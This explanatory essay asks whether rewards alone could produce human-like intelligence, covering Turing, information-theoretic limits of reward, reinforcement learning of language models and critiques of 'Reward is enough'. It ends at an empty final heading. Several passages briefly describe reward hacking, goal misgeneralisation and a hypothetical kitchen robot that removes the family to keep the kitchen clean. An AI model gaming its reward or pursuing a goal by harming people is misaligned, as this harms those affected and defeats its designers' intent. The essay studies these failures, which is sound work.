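# Could rewards and punishments alone produce human-like intelligence, and what would that say about instilling goals?

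## The question and the terms it uses

A dog owner can teach a dog to sit by giving it a biscuit each time it happens to sit, until it sits whenever it hears the word. A parent can teach a child to cross roads safely by saying "wait for the green man", without rewarding the child for waiting. The child then waits at that crossing and at crossings they have never seen before.

Psychologists have studied training by reward and punishment for more than a century, and computer scientists have turned it into one of the main ways of training artificial agents. Researchers disagree about whether it could produce human-like intelligence by itself. Some think it could in principle, and at least one well-funded company is trying. Others think that people become intelligent largely because other people talk to them, show them things and correct them, and that no amount of reward would replace this.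 The dispute also matters in practice because developers use rewards partly to give artificial agents particular goals.

### A rat, a lever and some food

A hungry rat in a box leans on a lever by accident, and a food pellet drops. The pellet is a *reward*, a pleasant or painful event that follows behaviour and changes how likely that behaviour is later. For an artificial agent, the reward is a number. A *punishment* is a negative reward, such as a shock or a score of minus one. The *reward function* is the rule that determines how much reward each situation or action yields. A much simplified reward function for this rat might give one unit for a pellet and zero for everything else.

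The rat's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, when the rat is beside the lever, it might press it one time in fifty and otherwise wander off. *Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

The words "over time" cause most of the difficulty. Food comes only at the lever, so a rat in the far corner gets nothing for its first step in the right direction. To learn that step it needs an estimate of where the step leads. This estimate is *value*, the total future reward that the learner expects from a situation or action. Researchers usually count later rewards for less, so that the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A standard way of learning values, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, is to apply this update after every move:

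V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the rat leaves, s′ the one it arrives in, r the reward on the way, and α a number that sets how fast it learns. The bracket is the gap between what the rat has just found and what it expected. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, all values start at zero, and the rat walks from the corner to the lever, presses it and eats. After the first trip, the place beside the lever has a value of 0.5, but the corner is still at zero because that place had no value yet when the rat arrived there. The second trip raises the corner to 0.225 and the third to 0.45. With enough trips, the corner settles at 0.9 and the place beside the lever at 1. Value has spread backwards from the food along the path to it, so the policy can now make moves that lead to places of higher value more likely.

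None of this starts until the rat first presses the lever. Reinforcement learning selects among things the learner already does, as Barto stresses, so the learner has to vary its behaviour. Animal trainers shorten the wait by *shaping*, or rewarding successive steps towards a behaviour the animal would not produce unprompted. They might reward a glance at the lever, then an approach, then a touch.

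This learning can also be undone. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) describe a person who likes honey and so learns to value trips to the grocer. If the grocer stops selling honey, the trips lose value. Likewise, a rat whose lever no longer delivers pellets will eventually stop pressing it. The child who keeps waiting at kerbs without any sweets fits this pattern less well, although approval or the fear of a scolding might be reinforcing the habit, as a pellet would.

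### Signs and instructions

A reward evaluates what the learner did but does not show which action would have been best. Barto treats this as a main difference between reinforcement learning and learning from labelled examples. A rat that gets no reward for grooming learns that grooming does not bring one, but not whether pressing the lever would.

*Instruction* closes that gap: the teacher tells or shows the learner what to do, instead of rewarding what it happens to do. Instruction usually works through *signs*. A sign is anything a learner takes to stand for something else, such as the green man, the word "wait" or a pointing finger. A smile can be both a reward and a sign, since the child may enjoy it and also take it to mean "correct". Ho and colleagues use the term *evaluative feedback* for reward or punishment that one agent gives another to change its behaviour, and argue that people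 learn from it best when they treat it as a message.

Reward is only one of the many tools a teacher can use. *Raising AI*, by Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, lists nine ways to tutor people, animals or machines. One is to give extra rewards along the way. Some rearrange the task, for instance by splitting it into parts or starting with easy cases. Others are forms of instruction: moving the pupil's limbs, demonstrating, calling out what to do next, and explaining beforehand.

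These methods require more of the learner than rewards do, because an explanation is useless to a learner that cannot connect the words with anything it can perceive or do. But rewards can help to build that connection. In one example from Bieger and colleagues, a simple reinforcement learner worked on a small sliding puzzle while a coach named the right move. The advice was at first just another input with no meaning to the program, which had to learn by trial and error which move went with each piece of advice. It still needed fewer training steps than it did without a coach, though Bieger and colleagues state that these runs are illustrations and not an experiment. A dog learns "sit" in a similar way, since the word is only a noise to it until biscuits help it connect the word with the action.

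### Rewards from a trainer and rewards from the brain

An animal in training learns from both the trainer's schedule of treats and scoldings and an *inborn reward function* that makes food pleasant and pain unpleasant. An experimenter decides when a rat gets a food pellet, but did not make the rat like pellets. Singh, Lewis and Barto say in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) that the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which reward arrives from the outside world, is seriously misleading for animals. The pellet comes from outside, but the reward signal arises inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system.

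Singh and colleagues tested how much a reward function can contain, using a simulated animal that lived for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, which stands for success in evolution, rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers searched 3,240 reward functions for the ones that produced the fittest learners. Rewarding the animal only for not being hungry did very poorly, even though that reward matched the measure of fitness. The best function also penalized thirst, giving a reward of −0.05 when the animal was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. The size of the penalty mattered too, because functions that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the animal well watered but lowered its fitness.

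So the best inborn rewards differed from the goal they served. They also encoded the fact that thirst gets in the way of eating, so no individual animal had to discover it. An animal that appears to learn from a few treats may be relying on a lot of inborn information like this.

Humans may have many inborn rewards. An essay in the magazine Asterisk presents the theory of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly fixed part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies the training signals. On this account, evolution built in rewards for food and warmth, and also for play, exploration, mimicry and social bonding, because a reward for survival itself would come too late for the individual to learn from. Byrnes argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* that the fixed part should stay fixed, since a circuit that learned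 to maximise a signal it calculated itself would hardly produce useful behaviour. According to the Asterisk essay, the theory's details are far from validated. If it is even roughly right, a parent who praises a child is relying on machinery that the parent did not design and could not describe. An artificial agent, by contrast, has no reward function until somebody supplies one.

### Four readings of "from rewards alone"

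The word "alone" can mean at least four things, and many disagreements come from sliding between them.

1. *Reward is the teacher's only channel to the pupil.* The teacher may give biscuits, shocks or scores, but no words, gestures or demonstrations. Alan Turing considered this case in 1950 for his "child machine", a simple program that people would educate as they educate a child.
2. *Reward is the only training objective, but the surroundings may contain speech, books and other agents.* The learner may pick up a language or copy its neighbours, provided that doing so brings reward.
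3. *Reward comes after learning from human examples.* The learner first absorbs what people have written or done, and rewards then adjust the result.
4. *Evolution counts as the trainer.* Survival and reproduction are the reward, and the human brain, with its capacity for learning from other people, is what that reward produced.

Whether rewards alone taught the child at the crossing to wait depends on the reading. On reading 1 they did not, because the parent used a sentence. On reading 2 perhaps they did, if the child learned what "wait" means because understanding its parents brought it comfort, food and approval. A child who first copied other pedestrians and was then praised for it would fit reading 3. On reading 4 the answer is yes almost by definition, which is why that reading is of little use to anyone who wants to teach something.

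The best-known claim in this area belongs under reading 2. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows the abilities of natural and artificial intelligence, including language, social intelligence and imitation. Evidence that children need conversation would seriously challenge reading 1, but it does not refute this proposal, because conversation may be part of the surroundings.

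David Silver, the first author, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that pursues a stricter version. Its investor Sequoia Capital, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, sums up the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and likens its method to operant conditioning, the psychologists' term for training by consequences.

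Writers most often confuse the readings when they discuss evolution. Another investor's page, EQT Ventures' *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*, observes that evolution had no intelligence to imitate and only survival as feedback, then moves to a machine that learns everything from its own experience. That step from reading 4 to reading 2 needs an argument. Evolution worked on whole populations for billions of years and produced a brain with its reward function already in place, whereas a single learner has one lifetime and a different starting point. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) is more careful. It accepts the reward thesis if survival counts as the ultimate reward, but says that implementing it gets very complicated. A harsher piece on the same site, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the thesis "so vague as to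 be almost meaningless". That seems too strong once the readings are separated, but it is a fair criticism of arguments that mix them.

### How developers train language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the main case of reading 3. Their training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in human-written text, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Nobody rewards the model for accomplishing anything at this stage. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe the next stage as fine-tuning with expert human examples and preferences. The examples are model answers for the program to copy. The preferences are used for reinforcement learning. People rate or compare answers, a second program usually learns to predict their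 ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Where software can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, the result of the check can serve as the reward instead. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems this way by interacting with a formal proving system, and TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that it earned a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The newer "reasoning" models also use reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

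### Abilities and goals

TechRepublic also says that AlphaProof's developers taught it to want certain rewards. A medal is good evidence that the system can prove theorems, but it doesn't show what the system wants, if anything. This distinction between abilities and goals applies throughout the subject, so there are two questions to answer. The first is whether reward can produce the abilities that make up a human-like intelligence, such as planning, language and learning new tasks quickly. The second is whether reward can determine the goals of a system that has those abilities.

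A *goal* here is an outcome that an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about, including in situations it was not trained on. Because the definition includes those situations, an agent's goal is hard to identify from its behaviour in training. A dog that sits for biscuits may want the biscuit or the owner's attention, and nobody can tell which as long as the two arrive together. A child waiting at the kerb may want to cross safely or to avoid a scolding. Seeing what the child does when the traffic light is broken and no parent is there would help to tell which. When a learner picks up a goal that earned reward in training but differs from the intended goal in other situations, researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

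Problems can also start earlier, with the reward itself. Bieger and colleagues describe a chess pupil who gets points for capturing pieces. If the points matter too much, the pupil may pass up a winning move to prolong the game and capture more. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. It doesn't require a lack of skill, since a better player would find more pieces to capture.

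That is why someone can accept the claim about abilities and still reject the claim about goals. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, where "aligned" means that the artificial general intelligence has the goals people intended. Byrnes's theory, which draws on neuroscience, leads to the same conclusion. The Asterisk essay notes that even if engineers could copy the brain's division between a learner and a built-in source of reward, they would still have to work out which rewards lead to prosocial motives and which to selfish ones.

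## How much information rewards and punishments carry

A reward carries very little information, which limits what a teacher can convey with rewards alone. Turing made this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) while explaining how people might educate his "child machine". He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. On this view, nearly everything an adult knows must be added later.

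Turing thought rewards and punishments could "at best be a part of the teaching process". He argued that if a teacher has no other way to communicate with a pupil, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child learning Felicia Hemans's poem "Casabianca". If the child could discover the text only by asking yes/no questions, as in the game Twenty Questions, and every "no" was a blow, the child would be very sore by the end.

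His solution was to add what he called "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher first uses rewards and punishments to train the pupil to obey orders in some language. The teacher can then give orders through the unemotional channels, and needs far fewer rewards and punishments. The sliding-puzzle program that had to learn what its coach's advice meant worked similarly.

Turing also mentioned Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand. He took her case to show that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other by some means. Her case supports his claim that almost any channel of communication will do, but it doesn't test what rewards could achieve alone, because the spelled words were already signs.

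### Turing's pleasure and pain machine

Turing had tried something close to training by reward alone. In 1948 he described a "P-type" machine, which started with an incomplete program. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot explains in *Child machines* that the machine filled gaps in this program with tentative entries, which a "pain" input cancelled and a "pleasure" input made permanent. Turing hoped that wrong behaviour would become rare if the teacher applied pain when the machine went wrong and pleasure when it did especially well.

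Turing used the words "pain" and "pleasure" partly as a joke. He said that his definitions of the two signals did not presuppose feelings in the machine, and Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, points out that one could just as well call a pain signal a cancellation instruction. "Unemotional" communication was anything the teacher sent by means other than these two signals. The P-type also had inputs for this, which Turing called "sense stimuli".

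Turing found the results disappointing. His method included letting the machine run under constant pain, and a signal that never changes carries no information about which actions were wrong. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. Turing thought one could probably train a P-type into a universal machine, one that can carry out any program, but that this would be hard without an organised external memory. Proudfoot reports that he also admitted his method was not much like the way people teach children. The experiment is weak evidence about rewards in general because it was one man's attempt with an odd procedure, at a time when the only programmable "computers" he could use were people following rules with pencil and paper.

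### Counting in bits

Information theory makes Turing's argument more exact. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Less likely answers carry more: an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If a pupil succeeds with probability p, then finding out whether it succeeded carries, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

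This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. A success would then be very informative, but it happens once in a hundred tries, and each failure just confirms what the pupil expected.

If the pupil instead sees the correct answer, having given it a probability of 0.01, that answer carries log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information. This is roughly 80 times as much as the average reward carries in the same situation.

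H(p) is also about 0.08 when p is 0.99, so rewards carry little information for pupils who nearly always succeed. A teacher can convey the most information with each reward by setting tasks that the pupil manages about half the time. Shaping helps partly because it replaces one task the animal would almost never complete with several that it might.

A reward or punishment therefore usually carries less than Turing's limit of one bit. But the limit is slightly too low, because doing nothing can also be informative. A teacher who can reward, punish or stay silent has three possible responses, which can carry up to log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, each time. This changes the totals a little but does not affect the argument.

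### What it would take to learn "Casabianca"

"Casabianca" has 40 lines and 241 words, or about 1,240 characters counting spaces but not punctuation. To convert this to bits, we need to know how predictable English is. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, studied this in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He defined the *entropy* of a language as the average number of binary digits needed per letter when the language is encoded as efficiently as possible.

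Shannon's experiment resembled Turing's game without the blows. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* describes one version, in which a person saw 100 characters from a book and guessed the next one until they got it right. The text used only 27 symbols, the letters and the space. Because people can guess much of what comes next, Shannon concluded that long stretches of English carry only around one bit per character. At that rate, the poem holds about 1,240 bits for a pupil who knows English well. It holds about 5,900 for a pupil who knows only the 27 symbols, because each character then carries log₂(27), or about 4.8 bits.

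The table gives rough numbers for both pupils, on the assumption that all lines are equally long.

| What the teacher does | Pupil who knows English well | Pupil who knows only the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the best possible yes/no questions | 1,240 answers | 5,900 answers |
| Rewards or punishes each guessed character | At least 1,240 guesses | 17,400 guesses |
| Rewards only a complete correct line | 2 billion tries per line | 10⁴⁴ tries per line |
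| Rewards only the complete poem | 10³⁷³ tries | 10¹⁷⁷⁵ tries |
| Recites the poem | One hearing | One hearing |

With the best possible questions, about half the answers would be "no", so even the child who knows English would receive about 620 blows. The child who knows only the symbols and guesses them one at a time would receive about 16,000. If the reward comes only for the complete poem, neither child will ever learn it, because a child who gets most of the poem right can't tell which characters were wrong and so learns almost nothing from the attempt.

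Reciting the poem takes about two minutes and delivers all of the information. The calculation measures only how much reaches the pupil, and few children would remember the poem after one hearing.

### What the argument doesn't rule out

Turing named three things that shape an adult mind: its state at birth, its education, and other experience that we would not call education. His limit applies only to education in which the teacher can do nothing but reward and punish. This case is reading 1 of "from rewards alone".

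Under reading 2, the learner also has its own observations. For example, a master carpenter might say nothing to his apprentice and either pay him or not at the end of each week. The pay carries at most one bit a week, but the apprentice may have learned a great deal that week by watching how wood splits and what other carpenters do. The pay only has to indicate which results his master wants, out of those he already knows how to produce. So Turing's argument doesn't rule out the proposal that maximising reward is enough.

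The small amount of information in each reward is a serious problem for the idea that a teacher could fill Turing's notebook with rewards. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than 10⁹ bits of storage to pass for a human in typed conversation, about half of what he estimated for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A teacher who gave one reward per second, each carrying a full bit, for sixteen hours a day would need more than 47 years to supply that much. Turing's figure was only a guess, and a machine could fill much of its storage by observation or start with it already full, but then most of its information would not come from the teacher's rewards.

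The teacher can also give rewards that carry more information. A mark out of ten carries up to 3.3 bits if all ten marks are equally likely, and the table shows how much it helps to reward each character instead of each line. Both changes require a teacher who can judge partial successes.

Finally, a pupil who already knows a lot may need very few bits. Suppose a child knows ten poems by heart and has to find out which one the teacher wants to hear. That takes about 3.3 bits, so four yes/no answers are always enough. After four rewards or punishments, the child recites "Casabianca" perfectly, but only because the child already knew the poem and the signals showed which one to recite.

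### Estimates for language models

Language models are in a similar position to this child, because pretraining gives them a lot of knowledge before they receive any rewards. Several researchers have recently tried to work out how much information the rewards add, compared with what a model gets in pretraining from each *token* (a word or piece of a word).

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, a model writes a solution, often thousands of tokens long, and then gets one reward based on whether the answer is right. Each attempt, or *episode*, therefore supplies about one bit of information. The AI company Thinking Machines estimates in *LoRA Without Regret* that this is around a thousand times less information per token than a model gets from learning to predict text.

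If so, a model should need very little room for what it learns from rewards. The company's researchers tested this with a technique called LoRA, which leaves the model's existing parameters (its adjustable numbers) alone and trains a small add-on. They rewarded a model with about 8 billion parameters for correct answers to maths problems. An add-on with 3 million parameters did as well as retraining the entire model. One of these runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. When the researchers trained models to predict text from larger datasets, small add-ons ran out of room and learned more slowly. These results fit the estimate but don't prove it, because a small add-on might also be enough if the model was already close to solving the problems.

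Thinking Machines did the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that trained on 5.3 million episodes and so received at most 5.3 million bits. At one bit per character, that is the information in about a million words of English, or ten novels. Today's leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found a starker contrast in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimated that each token gives a model at most 16 bits early in pretraining, when it knows nothing about what comes next, and about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A model that learns only whether its attempt succeeded gets at most one bit per attempt. Reasoning models were using more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, Ord guessed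 a million tokens per attempt, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. Companies rarely publish these lengths, so he inferred them from DeepSeek's models and from the token budgets in outside tests. The information per token should fall further as tasks get longer, since a model that learned only whether a month-long project had succeeded would get at most one bit a month.

Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may not learn everything that its training data could teach it. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. The bits also differ in value, since a lot of what a model learns in pretraining is useless, like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that reward training makes models very good at the tasks developers choose but adds fewer of the unplanned abilities that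 pretraining produced.

### Why so few bits can do so much

Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's published results to compare adding computation during reward training with adding it when the model answers. He found that matching the improvement from 100 times more computation at answering time typically takes 10,000 times more computation in reward training. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied that this finding rests on limited data and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

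The bit-counting argument doesn't settle that dispute. If reward training always gave 10,000 times less information for the same computation, it would need 10,000 times more computation to make the same progress, but each further doubling would help as much as before. Returns would shrink faster only if the disadvantage grew during training. It may well grow, because each solution gets a single reward however long it is, and models tend to write longer solutions as training goes on, as Thinking Machines also observed.

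A bigger puzzle is why reward training works so well. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), models often improve a lot within as few as ten training steps, which is basically impossible in pretraining. Developers can also train a model to copy its own successful solutions. This works less well than rewards, even though it gives the model something to learn from at every token and should easily win if only the number of bits mattered. The essay's explanation is that most of what a model learns from predicting each word has little to do with solving the problem, whereas the reward depends only on whether the model solved it.

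This explanation seems plausible to me as far as the direction goes, but the essay calls itself speculative and reports no new experiments.

The reward is also less precise than it seems. A model can fail for putting a correct answer in the wrong format. And a single reward for thousands of tokens does not identify which ones made the difference.

The essay accepts Turing's limit when the learner has much to learn. Rewards can make small changes to what a model already does, but they cannot teach it language from scratch. An untrained model that picked one token at random from 100,000 would get about 0.0002 bits from learning whether it was right, compared with more than 16 from seeing the right token. Even after pretraining, a model may succeed at a new kind of task too rarely for rewards to help. Developers then first train it on examples that resemble the task, which serve the same purpose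 as Turing's "unemotional" channels.

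## The claim that reward is enough, and the objections

Silver and colleagues expect an agent to learn from its surroundings the abilities that its rewards don't specify. In one of their examples, an agent's only reward is +1 for each round pebble it collects. At first it only needs to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it might have to find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps found a pebble-collecting company.

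The argument has four steps:

1. The environment is so rich that an agent cannot collect much reward without many different abilities.
2. The reward can be simple, and many different rewards would do, because an agent that wants pebbles, food or a full battery has to see, move and plan in any case.
3. The agent can keep changing its behaviour in ways that bring more reward.
4. It will therefore eventually acquire every ability that the environment repeatedly demands.

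Silver and colleagues claim that an agent would learn grammar while pursuing some other goal, such as food. This claim is stronger than saying a trainer could get grammatical sentences by rewarding them directly.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. An agent that speaks fluently may get help with its pebbles, but an agent that utters a few random syllables will not, so a learner might never progress beyond walking along the beach. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent can't learn over long periods without feedback along the way. The argument doesn't settle the factual question of whether the world provides such feedback for half-learned language.

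It also matters which abilities an agent needs to get reward in its environment. Squirrels live among people and eat well without knowing any English, so a rich environment and a simple reward need not lead to human-like intelligence. This is compatible with the hypothesis, since Silver and colleagues expect different rewards and environments to produce different kinds of intelligence.

### Language, social intelligence and imitation

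In 2021, Silver and colleagues knew that programs trained to predict text were doing well, but they thought prediction would miss part of what people do with language. For example, two people talk while carrying an awkward object, a salesperson adjusts what they say to make the sale, and a society facing a new disease may need to say things that no existing text contains. Silver and colleagues treat speaking as an action and hearing as an observation, like any others. An agent that understands "danger" avoids harm, and one that can say "fetch" near a dog gets things brought to it. An agent that had to negotiate for food would benefit from more complex language. This explains why language is useful to an agent surrounded by others who already understand it, but not how quickly the agent could learn it.

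Silver and colleagues' account of social intelligence departs from game theory, which usually looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But if an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an agent that notices this can always play paper, winning half the games and losing only a quarter. On Silver and colleagues' account, a reward-maximiser treats other agents as part of its environment and can profit from their mistakes. Against opponents who learn, it may have to bluff or act unpredictably.

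Silver and colleagues speculate that reward could also drive learning from others, because watching them is often a fast way to get more reward. Programs that imitate usually get a record of a teacher's actions to reproduce, but a baby watching its mother has no such record and has to work out how her body corresponds to its own, often with part of her out of sight. It may do better to copy her choice of food than her hand movements, and some of the people it watches will be bad examples.

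All three accounts count other people as part of the learner's surroundings, as reading 2 of "alone" allows, and Silver and colleagues list friends, teachers and libraries among the things that shape a human brain. They also allow inborn knowledge, since a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had time to learn, and they let a designer build the equivalent into a machine. The learner may also train itself to predict what it will observe next, if that helps it get reward later. These allowances make the hypothesis easier to defend, but they also mean that reward acts much less alone than the title *Reward is enough* suggests.

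### Is the claim too vague to test?

Herbert Roitblat, who called the thesis almost meaningless in TechTalks, also thinks it is circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward. Saying that maximising reward produces intelligence is then close to saying that achieving goals produces the ability to achieve goals. Roitblat compares this to the student in Molière who says opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

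The best reply is that the separate abilities have their own definitions. Silver and colleagues suggest that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would learn to talk children into making less mess. That prediction could turn out to be false, though Roitblat is right that it would be hard to test. If the robot never learned to talk, a defender could say that the kitchen was too simple or the learner too weak. A fair test would have to fix the environment, the learner and the amount of training in advance.

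Roitblat also objects that learning from rewards relies on hidden help. The main evidence in the 2021 paper is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its designers gave it the rules, a way of searching through possible moves and a network that turns a board position into probabilities for each move. AlphaZero did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns or that it couldn't throw the board on the floor. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had a similar advantage with his pigeons, which will peck a lit key in a dark box even without a reward. Roitblat concludes that rewards only select among actions, which something else has to supply.

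A reader replied under the article that neither Skinner nor the DeepMind group thinks a brain starts out blank, and that survival and reproduction shaped what it starts with. Applied to machines, this is a concession that designers do part of the work. The point about selection, however, is weaker than it looks, because a program that can print any character can already print "Casabianca". It would practically never do so by chance, but that is an objection about how long it would take, not about what reward can select.

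### A return to behaviourism?

Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, makes a historical objection in a paper also called *Reward Is Not Enough*. He thinks the hypothesis revives radical behaviourism, Skinner's view that an animal's genes and history of rewards explain what it does, and that its thoughts are secondary. Silver and colleagues had said that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because the agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that radical behaviourists also allowed for internal states.

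He seems right about the resemblance, but it matters less for engineering than for psychology. Skinner wanted to explain behaviour without looking inside the animal. Someone building an agent has to design the inside, and can give it a memory, a model of the world and a way to plan. So behaviourism's failure as a theory of people doesn't show that such an agent would fail.

Glukhov makes a more interesting argument about inventions, using two ways to protect a message from errors. One is to send the message several times, and gradual improvement could find the best number of repetitions. The other is to use block codes, which attach a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can find and repair errors. This requires sending far less extra data. Glukhov thinks optimising would never lead from repetition to block codes, because the second idea isn't an improved version of the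 first. AlphaZero is some evidence against him, since it found openings that were new to human players, but it was given every possible move in the game.

He also points out that the robot could keep the kitchen permanently clean by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. This is an objection to the robot's goal rather than its ability, since the plan would take considerable ability to carry out.

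### Can one number stand for several aims?

Animals need food, water, safety and company, and these needs often conflict. Silver and colleagues say that a single number can represent a weighted combination of aims. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that a weighted sum misses some good compromises whatever the weights.

Suppose an animal can spend its day in one of three places. In the open field it gets 10 units of food and no safety. In its burrow it gets 10 units of safety and no food. At the edge of the wood it gets 4 of each. If food has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

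- field: 10w
- burrow: 10(1 − w)
- edge of the wood: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

Whatever the weights, either the field or the burrow scores at least 5, so the animal never goes to the edge of the wood. But it would be eaten if it always stayed in the field, and would starve if it never left its burrow.

But a reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If it equals the smaller of the two amounts, the totals are 0, 0 and 4, and the edge of the wood scores highest. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent some preferences, such as one where the tiniest gain in safety outweighs any amount of food. This is correct when the amounts can vary continuously, but it is doubtful whether any animal has such preferences, and putting a very large weight on safety would come close to reproducing them.

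Their argument about changing needs is stronger in practice. An agent that receives separate rewards for food and water can learn about both at once and switch as soon as its needs change, whereas an agent that receives only the total may have to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues think brains work like the first agent, and point to a region at the front of the brain that appears to value different things on a common scale, with weights that shift so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. But a single reward can also change with hunger. The best reward function for Singh and colleagues' simulated animal depended on whether it was hungry, thirsty or both.

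The two sides' views are fairly close. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single numerical reward is enough for learning, imitation and some uses of language, though they doubt it would produce subtler uses, such as persuading somebody without losing their trust. They also grant that an agent with one reward might develop several internal ones, as evolution's single criterion led to hunger, thirst and other drives, but they think it is more practical to build the separate rewards in.

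### Parts of a brain that reward should not train

Byrnes's objection in *Reward Is Not Enough* concerns what happens inside the learner. His example is designing a young bird that has to learn to sing. If better singing brings more reward, the bird will improve its notes, but practice will be least rewarding when the bird sings badly and needs it most. If worse singing brings more reward, the bird will practise a lot and learn to sing badly. Byrnes says evolution solved this by sending different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for better singing, and the part that chooses between practising and foraging gets more reward for practising when the song is bad.

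His other example is a camper called Ned, who hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If a single learning rule changed Ned's whole brain to make such experiences less likely, he might sensibly stop camping there, but he might also stop opening his eyes when he hears scuttling, or stop recognising spiders. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain's early processing of sights and sounds learns by prediction and not from reward.

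One could answer that a man who can't see spiders will eventually get bitten, so a learner that counted all its future rewards would keep its eyesight. But bites can teach this only if they are frequent enough to learn from and not fatal. Learning from prediction is much safer, because a person's eyes can correct their expectations thousands of times a day without anything bad happening.

Byrnes expects his opponents to say that a system with several parts and several signals is still reinforcement learning, only more sophisticated. Silver and colleagues allow for prediction, which suggests they would say this. A comment on the post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* likewise attributes much of the controversy to how broadly people define reinforcement learning. But the dispute is not only about definitions. If Byrnes is right, anyone who builds a learner around one reward signal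 and trains every part of it on that signal will end up with a poor learner. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, describes its author's 2016 proposal that evolution probably built many specific training signals into the brain. This fits Byrnes's view, but it too is a conjecture.

### "Enough" in principle, and the example of evolution

Even if all these replies succeed, Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience a learner would need. Their answer to the worry that reward is too thin a signal is a research plan. They list things that could speed up learning, such as value estimates, predictions and watching others, then say they accept the challenge and hope other researchers will join them. This kind of argument can show that language or planning doesn't logically require its own objective, but not that any particular learner will acquire them, or will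 do so in a decade instead of a billion years.

Because evolution produced humans, Byrnes accepts them as an existence proof under reading 4 of "alone", but he calls the resulting claim trivial. He complains that Silver and colleagues don't clearly separate evolution from learning within an animal's lifetime. They do discuss both, suggesting that selection for reproductive success explains the baby's brain and that trial and error with an inborn reward explains how it becomes an adult's. The existence of humans supports only the first suggestion, because a child's learning also involves other people and, if Byrnes is right, a good deal of prediction.

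Glukhov denies that evolution maximises anything. Most genetic changes make little difference to fitness, he argues, and the process has no direction and doesn't necessarily lead to more complex organisms. Plants make up most of the living matter on Earth, with bacteria a distant second. The existence proof still holds, because people exist whether or not evolution maximises anything. But his argument does weaken the idea that a rich world requires intelligence, since the same planet and criterion produced only one species with language and a vast number that survive without it. We also can't use our own existence to estimate how likely human-like intelligence was to evolve, because only an intelligent species could ask the question.

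Evolution took at least 3.5 billion years to produce human intelligence, with huge numbers of organisms taking part at every moment. Engineers might need far less time and far fewer trials, since they can copy what evolution found. But anything they copy is something their machine doesn't have to learn from reward.

### From reward to experience

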